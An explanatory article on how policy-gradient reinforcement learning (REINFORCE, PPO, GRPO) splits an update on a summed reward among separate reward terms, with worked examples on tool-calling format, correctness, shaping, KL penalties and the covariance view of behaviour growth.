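# How policy gradients divide a summed reward among behaviors

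## Policies, rewards and advantages

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model produces an output, a scoring procedure gives it a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. After a large language model has learned to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning to improve it at tasks such as mathematics, programming and using software tools. They often want several things from one response, such as a correct answer, a layout that another program can read, and a reasonable length. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual approach as scoring each of these separately, adding up the scores and running the ordinary algorithm on the sum.

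In *ToolRL*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) trained language models this way to call tools, that is, to write requests that outside software executes. The model has to put its reasoning, tool calls and reply between prescribed tags. A format score is 1 if all the required tags appear in the right order and 0 otherwise. A correctness score compares the model's call with a reference call and gives points for matching the tool's name, the parameter names and each parameter value. These points are rescaled to run from −3 to 3, so the sum of the two scores is between −3 and 4.

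Suppose one response has perfect tags but a correctness score of 0, and another leaves out its reasoning tags but has a correctness score of 1. Both total 1, and the algorithm receives only the total. The algebra of a single update partly explains what the model learns from each score. It is harder to determine what a model responds to after thousands of updates, and researchers still disagree about it.

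### Expected reward and gradient ascent

A policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over responses. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it.

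The reward $R(x,y)$ is one number for the whole response. Since the model samples its responses at random, training aims at the average reward over prompts and responses:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right]$$

Reinforcement learning researchers call this the expected return, because in games or robotics an agent collects rewards over many steps and the return is their sum. When a response receives a single reward at the end, the return equals that reward.

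Gradient ascent raises $J$ in small steps. The gradient $\nabla_\theta J$ gives the rate at which $J$ changes as each parameter increases, and each step moves the parameters a little in the direction of the gradient: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J$, where $\alpha$ is the step size, or learning rate. Computing this gradient seems infeasible at first because there are too many possible responses to list, and the reward may come from a program that compares strings, which can't be differentiated.

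### REINFORCE and the score vector

The way around both problems takes one line. For a single prompt,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The first step holds because the parameters affect how often a response occurs but not its reward. The second multiplies and divides by the response's probability. The third uses the rule that the derivative of $\log u$ is the derivative of $u$ divided by $u$. The result is an average over the model's own responses, so we can estimate it from samples. We multiply each sampled response's reward by the gradient of its log-probability and take the mean, which doesn't require differentiating the reward function.

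The estimator comes from *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992), which introduced a class of algorithms called REINFORCE and proved that, with one common learning rate, their average update is proportional to the gradient of expected reward. Williams worked with networks of many randomly firing units and sent the same reward to all of them. The tokens of a language model's response also share a single reward. The log-probability of the response is a sum over tokens, so its gradient is too, and the reward multiplies every term.

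The vector $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is called the score vector of the response, a term from statistics that is unrelated to the scores that make up a reward. It has one entry per parameter and points in the direction that makes the response more likely. A positive multiplier moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative multiplier moves them the opposite way. The reward sets only the sign and size of the step, so all the information about what the response contained is in the score vector.

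A model with one parameter makes this concrete. Suppose the only thing left to learn is whether to write the tags, and the model writes them with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The score is then $1-p$ when the model writes the tags and $-p$ when it omits them, a case that Williams worked out for a single random unit. Suppose also that every tool call is perfect, so the total reward is 4 with tags and 3 without. The expected update, per unit of learning rate, is

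$$p \cdot 4(1-p) \;-\; (1-p) \cdot 3p \;=\; p(1-p)(4-3)$$

Only the difference between the two rewards survives. Had the totals been 104 and 103, the expected update would have been the same.

### Baselines and the advantage

Individual updates, however, often move $\theta$ in the wrong direction. With $p = 0.2$, a response with tags moves $\theta$ up by 3.2. On average, four in five responses have no tags, and each of these moves $\theta$ down by 0.6 because its positive reward of 3 makes omitting the tags more likely. The average update of 0.16 is in the right direction, but individual updates average out to this only over many samples.

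Subtracting a baseline, or reference value, from the reward removes most of this noise. The baseline here is the expected reward, $0.2 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 3 = 3.2$. A response with tags then has 0.8 left over and moves $\theta$ up by 0.64. A response without tags has −0.2 left over, which is multiplied by its score of −0.2 and moves $\theta$ up by 0.04. Both kinds of response now make the tags more likely. The expected update is still 0.16, but its variance falls from about 2.3 to about 0.06.

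The expected update stays the same for any policy and any baseline $b(x)$ that does not depend on the sampled response:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[b(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = b(x) \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b(x)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b(x)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Probabilities always sum to 1, so an equally strong push on every response cancels on average. The underlying fact is that the score vector averages to zero. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of an online course on the subject, calls this the expected grad-log-prob lemma. Most of what follows about separate rewards depends on this lemma.

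A baseline can change a training run even though it leaves the expected update unchanged. Williams noted that a single random unit with two possible outputs, always-positive rewards and no baseline follows a kind of biased random walk and can get stuck on the worse output, whereas a baseline between the two rewards always moves it toward the better one. *Policy Gradients*, a set of Stanford lecture slides from April 2026, gives the example of a simulated robot rewarded for forward velocity. In one batch it falls forwards, stumbles forwards, walks and runs. All four attempts have positive reward, so without a baseline the update encourages some falling. Subtracting the average reward makes the update discourage the attempts that did worse than average.

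The natural baseline is thus the reward that the policy can expect on that prompt. What remains is the advantage:

$$A(x,y) = R(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x,y')\right]$$

The advantage of a response is its reward minus the current policy's average reward on the same prompt, so it changes as the policy changes. A correct answer may have an advantage near zero on an easy question, but it has a large advantage on a question the model nearly always fails. When an algorithm treats each token as a separate action, the advantage of a token is the expected reward after choosing it minus the expected reward just before. In both cases, the policy gradient is the average of the advantage times the score vector.

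### Estimating the advantage with PPO and GRPO

Algorithms estimate the expected reward because they can't compute it exactly. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) at OpenAI in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO typically estimates expected reward with a critic, a second network that learns to predict the reward still to come from any point in an episode. The advantage is roughly the reward that followed minus the critic's prediction. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a language model's critic is usually another copy of the model. The critic's predictions differ from token to token, so tokens within one response can have different advantages. PPO also reuses each batch of samples for several updates. To keep these updates from changing the policy too much, it clips the objective, which removes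 the incentive to move a sampled action's probability more than a set fraction (commonly 20 percent) above or below its value at sampling time.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), keeps PPO's clipping but has no critic. It estimates the baseline from the rewards of several responses to the same prompt. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used 16 responses per question. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, usually divided by the group's standard deviation, which also affects how much each reward counts. Every token in the response gets the same advantage. The group mean breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the sampled response, because it includes that response's own reward. Lambert shows that subtracting the mean of all $G$ responses gives $(G-1)/G$ times the advantage from subtracting the mean of the other responses,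 which is unbiased. Subtracting the group mean therefore shrinks the expected update slightly, by a sixteenth when $G$ is 16, without changing its direction.

The tool-calling case shows what reaches the update. Suppose the reference call uses one tool with four parameters. Under the scoring rule of Qian and colleagues a response can then collect six points, and its correctness score is the number of points minus 3. Here is an invented group of four responses, before any division by the standard deviation:

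| Response | Correctness | Format | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything right | 3 | 1 | 4 | +3 |
| Right tool and parameter names, one value right, tags complete | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right tool and parameter names, two values right, tags missing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Right tool only, tags missing | −2 | 0 | −2 | −3 |

The group's mean total is 1. The two middle responses each scored 1, though in different ways, so neither contributes to the update. The update makes the whole first response more likely, including both its tags and its tool call, and makes the whole last response less likely.

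### Reward terms and stated weights

Each of the separately computed scores is a reward term, and the number by which the designer multiplies it before adding is its stated weight. With terms $r_1, \dots, r_n$ and stated weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the total reward is

$$R(x,y) = w_1 r_1(x,y) + \cdots + w_n r_n(x,y)$$

Qian and colleagues add their two terms, so both stated weights are 1. DeepSeek did the same for R1-Zero, the first version of its reasoning model, with one term for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the right tags. That model tended to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning, so for the full R1 model DeepSeek added a third term, the proportion of words in the target language. This term slightly lowered performance in DeepSeek's comparison, but the company kept it because people found the result easier to read.

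Later projects often set unequal weights. *ReasonXL* (2026), which trained models to reason in German, Italian, Spanish and French, gives accuracy a stated weight of 1.0, use of the right language 0.2 and format 0.1. It also penalizes repetition.

Adding a term to the reward can change the result a great deal. *How2Everything* (2026) studies models that write step-by-step instructions. Its main reward is a pass-or-fail score, and it adds a check on the format of the steps and a term that favors answers close in length to a reference answer. After training with the length term, Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, averaged 97 tokens per answer and scored 48.6 on the project's benchmark. In a preliminary run without the term, answers grew to 149 tokens and the score rose to 67.0. The paper attributes the higher score to verbosity. On that reading, the length term kept the model from raising its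 main reward by writing longer answers without improving the instructions.

Stated weights are only a rough guide to how strongly each term affects training. Qian and colleagues weight correctness and format equally, but correctness can change the total by 6 points and format by only 1. *MATCH* (2026), a more recent method for training tool calls, multiplies its format term by a small constant so that correct calls remain the main source of reward. A term's contribution to a given update depends on its advantage as well as its weight. The advantage of the total divides exactly into one part for each term, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means.

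## How one update divides among the reward terms

For a given prompt, let $V(x)$ be the policy's expected total reward, which serves as the baseline. The expectation of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expectations, so

$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\sum_k w_k r_k(x,y)\Big] = \sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[r_k(x,y)\right] = \sum_k w_k V_k(x)$$

where $V_k(x)$ is the policy's average score on term $k$ alone. Subtracting this baseline from the total reward of one response gives

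$$A(x,y) = \sum_k w_k r_k(x,y) - \sum_k w_k V_k(x) = \sum_k w_k\left[r_k(x,y) - V_k(x)\right] = \sum_k w_k A_k(x,y)$$

Here $A_k$ is the per-term advantage, or how much better the response did on term $k$ than the policy's responses to that prompt do on average. Multiplying by the score vector and averaging over responses gives the expected update:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\right] = \sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{E}\left[A_k\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\right] = \sum_k w_k \nabla_\theta J_k$$

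where $J_k$ is the expected value of term $k$. Each part is the policy gradient that the term would produce if it were the only reward. A step on the total is therefore the weighted sum of the steps that training on each term alone would take from the same parameters.

The split also holds for a single sampled response, where every per-term advantage multiplies the same score vector. The multiplier's sign and size can differ between terms, but each term's contribution lies along the same line. The contributions can lie along different lines only after averaging over several responses. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) calls the weighted sum the dominant practical way to train on several rewards, and lists interference between the rewards' gradients among the method's faults. Within one exact update, interference means that some of the terms' gradients partly cancel when added.

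The derivation requires all the expectations to use the same policy, the one that produced the responses. If term $k$ is the format score, for example, $V_k$ is the average format score of the policy that trains on the total, which may differ a lot from that of a policy trained on format alone. The advantage must also be exact, or its estimator must be linear in the rewards. Subtracting a group mean is linear, so the split is exact even for a group of four responses. Finally, the algorithm must not transform the advantages nonlinearly afterward. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the total and PPO's clipping both break this condition.

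*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) points out that each reward term can be as nonlinear as the designer likes. A format check can be a program with many branches. A gated reward, which is given only if another term passes a threshold, can also be included in the sum, provided the gated score counts as one term.

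### An example with four responses

Suppose a model has four possible responses to a prompt, all equally likely. Two are correct and two are incorrect, and one response in each pair has the right format. Correctness has a stated weight of 1 and format 0.5, so the average total reward is 0.75.

| Response | Correctness | Format | Total | Correctness part | Format part | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
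| 1. Correct, well formatted | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | +0.50 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| 2. Correct, badly formatted | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.50 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| 3. Wrong, well formatted | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.50 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 4. Wrong, badly formatted | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.75 |

The third response earned the format reward, and the update still makes it less likely. Its total of 0.5 is positive but below average.

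Suppose the policy has one parameter per response, and each response's probability is proportional to the exponential of its parameter. The expected update to each parameter is the response's probability times its advantage: +0.1875, +0.0625, −0.0625 and −0.1875. With a step size of 1, the four probabilities go from 25 percent each to 29.9, 26.4, 23.3 and 20.5 percent.

The total probability of well-formatted responses (the first and third) rises from 50 to about 53 percent, even though the third becomes less likely. The total for correct responses rises from 50 to about 56 percent. The right format is equally common among correct and wrong responses here, so for a small step the correctness term adds as much probability to the first response as it takes from the third. The whole gain in formatting therefore comes from the format term. When a behavior is more common among correct responses,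 the correctness term strengthens it too.

In a real network, responses share parameters. An update that makes the first response more likely may also make the third more likely, because the same parameters produce the formatting of both. This can happen despite the third response's advantage of −0.25, which sets only the multiplier on that response's own score vector.

The third response's advantage is $-0.5 + 0.5w$, where $w$ is the format weight, so it becomes positive once $w$ exceeds 1. At a weight of 2, the advantages are +1.5, −0.5, +0.5 and −1.5, and the update reinforces a wrong answer with good formatting and suppresses a correct answer without it. Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, call it advantage priority inversion when a secondary reward reverses the sign of a response's advantage under the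 primary reward. They note that a smaller weight makes inversions rarer but can't rule them out, because the sizes of the advantages vary. For example, on an easy prompt where 90 percent of responses are correct, a correct response has a correctness advantage of only +0.1. If half the responses have the right format, a missing format at weight 0.5 contributes −0.25, so a correct response without the format has a total advantage of −0.15.

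With the format weight at 2, the exact update still makes correct responses as a class more likely, despite the inversion. For a small step, it does so exactly as fast as before, because the correctness part hasn't changed. The format part only moves probability among the correct responses and among the wrong ones. This isn't guaranteed in a network with shared parameters, or with rewards that conflict. Yuan and colleagues propose keeping the secondary advantage when its sign agrees with that of the primary advantage. When the signs conflict, their method shrinks the primary advantage toward zero without letting it change sign. In their experiments, this gave the best results on the primary reward and the best or competitive secondary results. The identity above doesn't describe their update, because the combined advantage is no longer a weighted sum.

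### Terms that cancel

If a term gives every response to a prompt the same score, then $r_k = V_k$ for each response and the term's advantage is zero, regardless of the size of the score or the term's stated weight. A format term contributes nothing to the update once every response has the right format, although it may still account for a large share of the total reward. In a sampled group, it can also contribute nothing by chance, if all the responses pass or all fail.

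MacGlashan and colleagues measured the same effect in control tasks with an influence metric, which compares the direction in which the policy would change its action with and without a given reward term. A term with a large but nearly uniform value has little influence, because the agent receives most of that value whatever it does. In a simulated moon landing, several reward terms never gained much influence during training.

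The constant has to be the same per response, not per step. A bonus of 0.01 per token gives 1 point to a 100-token response and 5 points to a 500-token response, so it rewards length. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies reward functions written by language models, warns that repeated bonuses of this kind can favor longer episodes or delay their end.

However, some per-token rewards cancel. The baseline for a token may depend on anything that came before it, so it can vary from token to token. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) proves that, for language models, adding a quantity that depends only on the prompt and the earlier tokens leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged.

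Potential-based shaping makes use of this to add rewards along the way. The designer picks a potential, a function $\Phi(s)$ that assigns a number to every state. For a language model, the state $s$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the potential might be the estimated chance that the model will solve the problem from there. Each move from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns an extra reward

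$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the number by which the algorithm multiplies a reward for each step of delay.

When $\gamma = 1$, the extra reward at each step is the change in potential. If a response's potential goes from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.2, and then to 0 because the potential at the end is defined as 0, its extra rewards are +0.2, −0.5 and −0.2. A better response that goes from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.95 to 0 receives +0.4, +0.05 and −0.95. Both sets of rewards sum to −0.5 because the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving minus the starting potential.

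The same holds from any point onward. From state $s$, the discounted extra rewards still to come always add up to $-\Phi(s)$, whatever the model does next. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the expected reward still to come after action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ for the expected reward before the policy has chosen an action. Shaping lowers both by $\Phi(s)$, and their difference stays the same:

$$\tilde{A}(s,a) = \left[Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)\right] - \left[V(s) - \Phi(s)\right] = A(s,a)$$

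Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that such rewards never change which policies are optimal. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may produce suboptimal policies. The statement about advantages appears in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) and holds for every policy, not just optimal ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) applies the cancellation to language models. It shows that two token-level rewards, one of them the log-probability of each token under a model trained on demonstrations, differ only by a potential and so have the same expected gradient.

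Shaping can still affect training, because algorithms work with estimated advantages. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for methods that learn $Q$ directly, adding shaping rewards leads to the same updates as adding the potential to the initial values. PPO's usual advantage estimator, generalized advantage estimation, can also be interpreted as shaping that uses the critic's predictions as the potential and then discounts the shaped rewards more steeply. Schulman and colleagues show that the steeper discounting reduces noise, but it also stops the potentials from canceling completely, so an inaccurate critic biases the update.

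The conditions are easy to violate. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that in episodes of finite length, the potential must be zero at every final state. If the better response above kept its potential of 0.95 at the end, it would have a real advantage over the other. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, rewards the change in a model's estimated correctness from before a tool call to after it. This reward has the form of a potential difference, but the method applies it to whole responses under GRPO's normalization, and the paper does not claim that the full procedure guarantees invariance.

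Sources differ on potentials that change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* cites a proof that invariance survives such changes. *Length Value Model* (2026), which uses the predicted remaining length as its potential, cautions that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes along with the policy. In a single exact policy-gradient update, the potential cancels as long as the same one scores every step in the batch. The next update can use a different potential, which also cancels, but a critic trained on the old shaped rewards will be out of date.

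### Different ways of splitting the same total

If we replace the correctness term in the four-response example with "correctness minus format" at weight 1, and raise the weight of format from 0.5 to 1.5, every total stays the same, and so does the update. But the third response's format part changes from +0.25 to +0.75, and the other term contributes −1 instead of the −0.5 that correctness contributed. The two parts add up to −0.25 in both cases.

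The size of a term's part of an update depends on which other terms the designer chose to list, so a claim that format supplied some fraction of the update makes sense only relative to a particular list. There is usually a natural list, because the terms come from separate programs that measure different things, but the algebra holds equally for any other list with the same sum.

In *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022) use this freedom to make the expected reward easier to learn, for instance in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, where rewards range from 10 to 5,000. They split one reward into its positive and negative amounts, into channels for small, medium and large amounts, or into several copies of itself with weights that sum to 1.

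How the total reward is split among terms doesn't affect the update if the algorithm receives only the total, even if it normalizes or clips that total. The split can affect the update when an algorithm processes the terms separately. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) trains a robot with an arm and legs, and groups its rewards into those for walking, handling objects and the timing of foot contacts. It normalizes each group's advantage before adding the three together, so moving a reward from one group to another would change the update even though the total reward stayed the same.

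### The KL penalty as a reward term

Training often includes a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's probabilities away from those of a fixed reference model, usually the model from before reinforcement learning. In its simplest form the penalty adds one more term to the total reward:

$$-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

with $\beta$ as its stated weight. A response that has become more likely than it was under the reference model loses reward, and one that has become less likely gains some.

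This term differs from the others in that its value for a given response depends on the parameters. The derivation of the policy gradient assumed that the parameters affect how often a response occurs but not its reward. Dropping that assumption adds a second piece to the gradient of the average log-ratio:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\right]$$

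The second piece is the average score vector, which is zero, so the algorithm can treat the log-ratio as a plain number at each update and add the penalty to the sum like any other term.

The penalty's advantages change as the policy moves, even if the reward function stays the same. If the reference model in the example gives each response a probability of 25 percent, the penalty is zero for all four responses at first. After the step above, its advantages (before multiplying by $\beta$) are about −0.17, −0.04, +0.08 and +0.21. They oppose the change the rewards just made, and they grow as the policy moves further from the reference model.

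*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that the result depends on how an implementation estimates the penalty and where it puts the estimate. A popular alternative to the log-ratio is $\rho - 1 - \log \rho$ for each token, where $\rho$ is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. This estimator has the same average as the log-ratio and less noise, but its derivative doesn't average to zero. GRPO implementations commonly put it in the loss, which the software differentiates, instead of in the reward. The penalty then contributes only the estimator's derivative to the update. The update omits the estimator times the score vector, so it doesn't follow the gradient of the intended penalty. If the plain log-ratio is put in the loss, it contributes zero on average and only adds noise.

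Shah and colleagues used these variants to train two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on mathematics problems. Putting the plain log-ratio in the loss made training unstable at several values of $\beta$, and putting the alternative estimator in the reward made training collapse. GRPO's version was stable despite its bias. Putting the plain log-ratio in the reward, the only unbiased variant, produced models that did better on both mathematics and other subjects. GRPO's update is still the sum of a reward part and a KL part, but its KL part differs from the one the identity gives.

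### One critic per term

In games, robotics and tool use, rewards can arrive at many points in an episode, and a critic has to predict how much is still to come. The same linearity applies. MacGlashan and colleagues prove it for a reward $R(s,a) = \sum_k w_k R_k(s,a)$:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_k w_k R_k(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_k(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \sum_k w_k Q_k^\pi(s,a)$$

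where every expectation starts from state $s$ and action $a$. The proof reorders the sums and takes the weights outside the expectation. Averaging over the policy's actions gives the same relation for $V^\pi$, and subtracting gives it for the advantage at each step.

A developer can replace a critic for the total reward with one that has a separate output for each term, and add up the predictions. Generalized advantage estimation is linear in the rewards and predictions, so if the separate predictions add up to the single critic's predictions, the separate advantages also add up to the advantages computed with that critic. Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, do this for PPO and compute a separate gradient for each term. They also rescale all the advantages by one common factor, which preserves the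 ratios between terms. Where the gradient of a secondary term, such as a penalty on effort, points against that of a task term, they depart from ordinary training by removing the conflicting component before adding the two gradients. Across their robot tasks, the benefit over standard PPO tended to be larger where the gradients conflicted more.

Separating the terms takes even less computation in GRPO because it has no critic. The training code has already computed each term's scores, and subtracting the term's group mean from them gives the per-term advantages.

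The superscript $\pi$ in the theorem means that each $Q_k^\pi$ must predict the future reward from term $k$ under the policy the agent actually follows, which serves all the terms. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied a design in which each reward has its own learner and a central arbitrator picks the action with the highest summed value. If the learners use Sarsa, which evaluates the actions the agent takes, the agent arrives at the best policy for the total reward. If they use Q-learning, the result is suboptimal, because each learner computes its values as if future actions will be the best ones for its own reward.

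*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives a simple case in which the agent gets stuck. The agent can wait or go to one of two goals, each worth 1 point, and going to one rules out the other. The discount factor is 0.9. Each goal has its own learner, which values waiting at 0.9 because it assumes the agent will go to its goal on the next step. Waiting therefore has a total value of 1.8, while going to either goal has a total value of 1, with 1 from one learner and 0 from the other. The agent waits, faces the same choice again, and waits forever. Learners that evaluated the policy of waiting would give it a value of 0.

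If every expectation uses the right policy, keeping separate critics doesn't change the exact update, but it does change the estimates. A network has to learn several predictions instead of one, and MacGlashan and colleagues found that a straightforward version performed worse than the ordinary algorithm (soft actor-critic, which trains two critics and takes the lower prediction to avoid overestimating). One cause was that taking the lower prediction separately for each term is not linear. Using all the predictions from whichever critic had the lower total worked better. Performance still suffered on a simulated four-legged robot, where episodes rarely ended early and the critics made very large errors when they did. MacGlashan and colleagues suspect that these errors partly cancel in a single critic, because the end of an episode stops both the rewards for moving forward and the penalties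 for moving. A method for balancing the critics' gradients fixed the problem, but cut training speed on one benchmark from 142 steps per second to 26.

This makes it possible to see what the agent expects from each term. In a two-legged walking task with obstacles, the penalty for falling had much more influence early in training than the reward for moving forward, and agents often learned to stand still. MacGlashan and colleagues started the penalty's weight near zero and raised it gradually, which improved early progress.

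Because the component values don't include the weights, a developer can also recompute the current policy's value under any new set of weights without retraining the critics. That calculation doesn't predict the policy that would result from training with the new weights. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains one policy to serve many weightings, gives the weights to its critic as an input even though the critic predicts unweighted returns, because a different weighting leads to different actions, which change how much of every reward the agent can expect.

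## Why a reward term strengthens behaviors that did not earn it

Developers usually care more about how often the model does something, such as checking its answers or using a certain phrase, than about the probability of any one response. Let $f(x,y)$ measure such a behavior. If a response either shows the behavior or doesn't, $f$ is 1 or 0, and its average over the policy's responses is the behavior's frequency. A reward term can raise that frequency even if the program that computes the term doesn't check for the behavior, as long as responses with the behavior score higher on the term, on average, than responses without it.

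### The covariance formula

Take a single prompt and a policy with a free parameter for every response, as in the four-response example. The ordinary gradient is the direction that gains the most reward for a given change in the parameters. The natural policy gradient is the direction that gains the most for a given change in the policy's probabilities, so it doesn't depend on how the parameters encode them. For each response's parameter, the ordinary gradient is the response's probability times its advantage. The natural gradient drops the probability and leaves the advantage alone. Each response's probability then changes at the rate

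$$\frac{d\pi(y \mid x)}{dt} = \pi(y \mid x)\,A(x,y)$$

where $t$ is training time, measured as the sum of the step sizes so far. Multiplying by $f$ and summing over responses gives the rate at which the behavior's average changes:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[f] = \sum_y f(x,y)\,\pi(y \mid x)\,A(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\left[f\,(R - V)\right] = \mathrm{Cov}(f, R) = \sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, r_k)$$

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when they tend to be high together and zero when they are independent. It is linear in each quantity, so the behavior's growth splits into one part per reward term, as the update does.

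For a habit with frequency $p$, the covariance takes a simpler form:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(f, r_k) = p(1-p)\left(\mathbb{E}[r_k \mid \text{habit}] - \mathbb{E}[r_k \mid \text{no habit}]\right)$$

Term $k$'s contribution depends on how common the habit is and on the gap in average score between responses with and without it.

When each prompt has its own parameters, a behavior's overall frequency changes at a rate equal to the average of its within-prompt covariances with reward. Suppose a model uses a phrase mostly on easy questions, but on any one question it succeeds equally often with and without the phrase. The phrase is correlated with success across all questions, but its covariance with success is zero on each question, so it gets no credit.

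### The replicator and Price equations

The equation for $\pi(y \mid x)$ above is the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, which describes how competing types spread through a population. Each type's share grows in proportion to its fitness minus the population's average fitness. In training, the responses are the types, their probabilities are the population shares and the total reward is the fitness. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) derives the equation from natural gradient ascent in the same way.

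The covariance formula has a counterpart in biology too. George Price published an equation in 1970 for how natural selection changes the average of a trait. In the notation used here, the version that Frank (2018), in *The Price equation program*, presents is

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[f] = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, f) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta f]$$

where $\omega$ is a type's relative fitness, the factor by which its share of the population grows. The second part covers changes in the trait itself, as when offspring differ from their parents. The text of a response doesn't change during training, so a response that contains a phrase always contains it, and the second part is zero. For a small step of size $\alpha$, the relative fitness is about $1 + \alpha A$, and the first part becomes $\alpha\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, R)$.

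Frank stresses that the Price equation only describes the consequences of a given change in the shares and does not by itself determine that change. Here, the training algorithm determines it.

The second part can matter when the measured property depends on the policy. One such property is a response's negative log-probability, whose average is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its responses are. In this case, the second part is zero for a small step because the average change in log-probability is zero, by the same lemma that lets us subtract a baseline. Entropy therefore changes only through the first part and falls at the rate $\mathrm{Cov}(\log \pi, A)$, a result that *No Free Lunch* (2025) derives for natural policy gradients. Responses become less varied if more likely responses tend to have higher advantages.

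### A penalized habit that still grows

Suppose half of a model's answers to a prompt are correct. A habit, such as restating the question first, appears in 80 percent of the correct answers and 20 percent of the wrong ones, so it appears in 50 percent of all answers. Since 40 percent of all answers are correct and contain the habit, the habit's covariance with correctness is $0.4 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.15$.

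The developer dislikes the habit and subtracts $w$ from the reward whenever it appears. The covariance of the habit with itself is its variance, $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, so the penalty contributes $-0.25w$. The habit's frequency changes at the rate

$$0.15 - 0.25w$$

At $w = 0.5$ this is $+0.025$, so the habit becomes more common even though each occurrence lowers the reward by half as much as a correct answer raises it.

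| Response | Share | Total reward | Advantage | Rate of change in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with habit | 40% | 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.100 |
| Correct, without habit | 10% | 1.0 | +0.75 | +0.075 |
| Wrong, with habit | 10% | −0.5 | −0.75 | −0.075 |
| Wrong, without habit | 40% | 0.0 | −0.25 | −0.100 |

Correct answers without the habit have the highest advantage and grow fastest relative to their share. But correct answers with the habit are four times as common, and their gain outweighs the loss among wrong answers with the habit.

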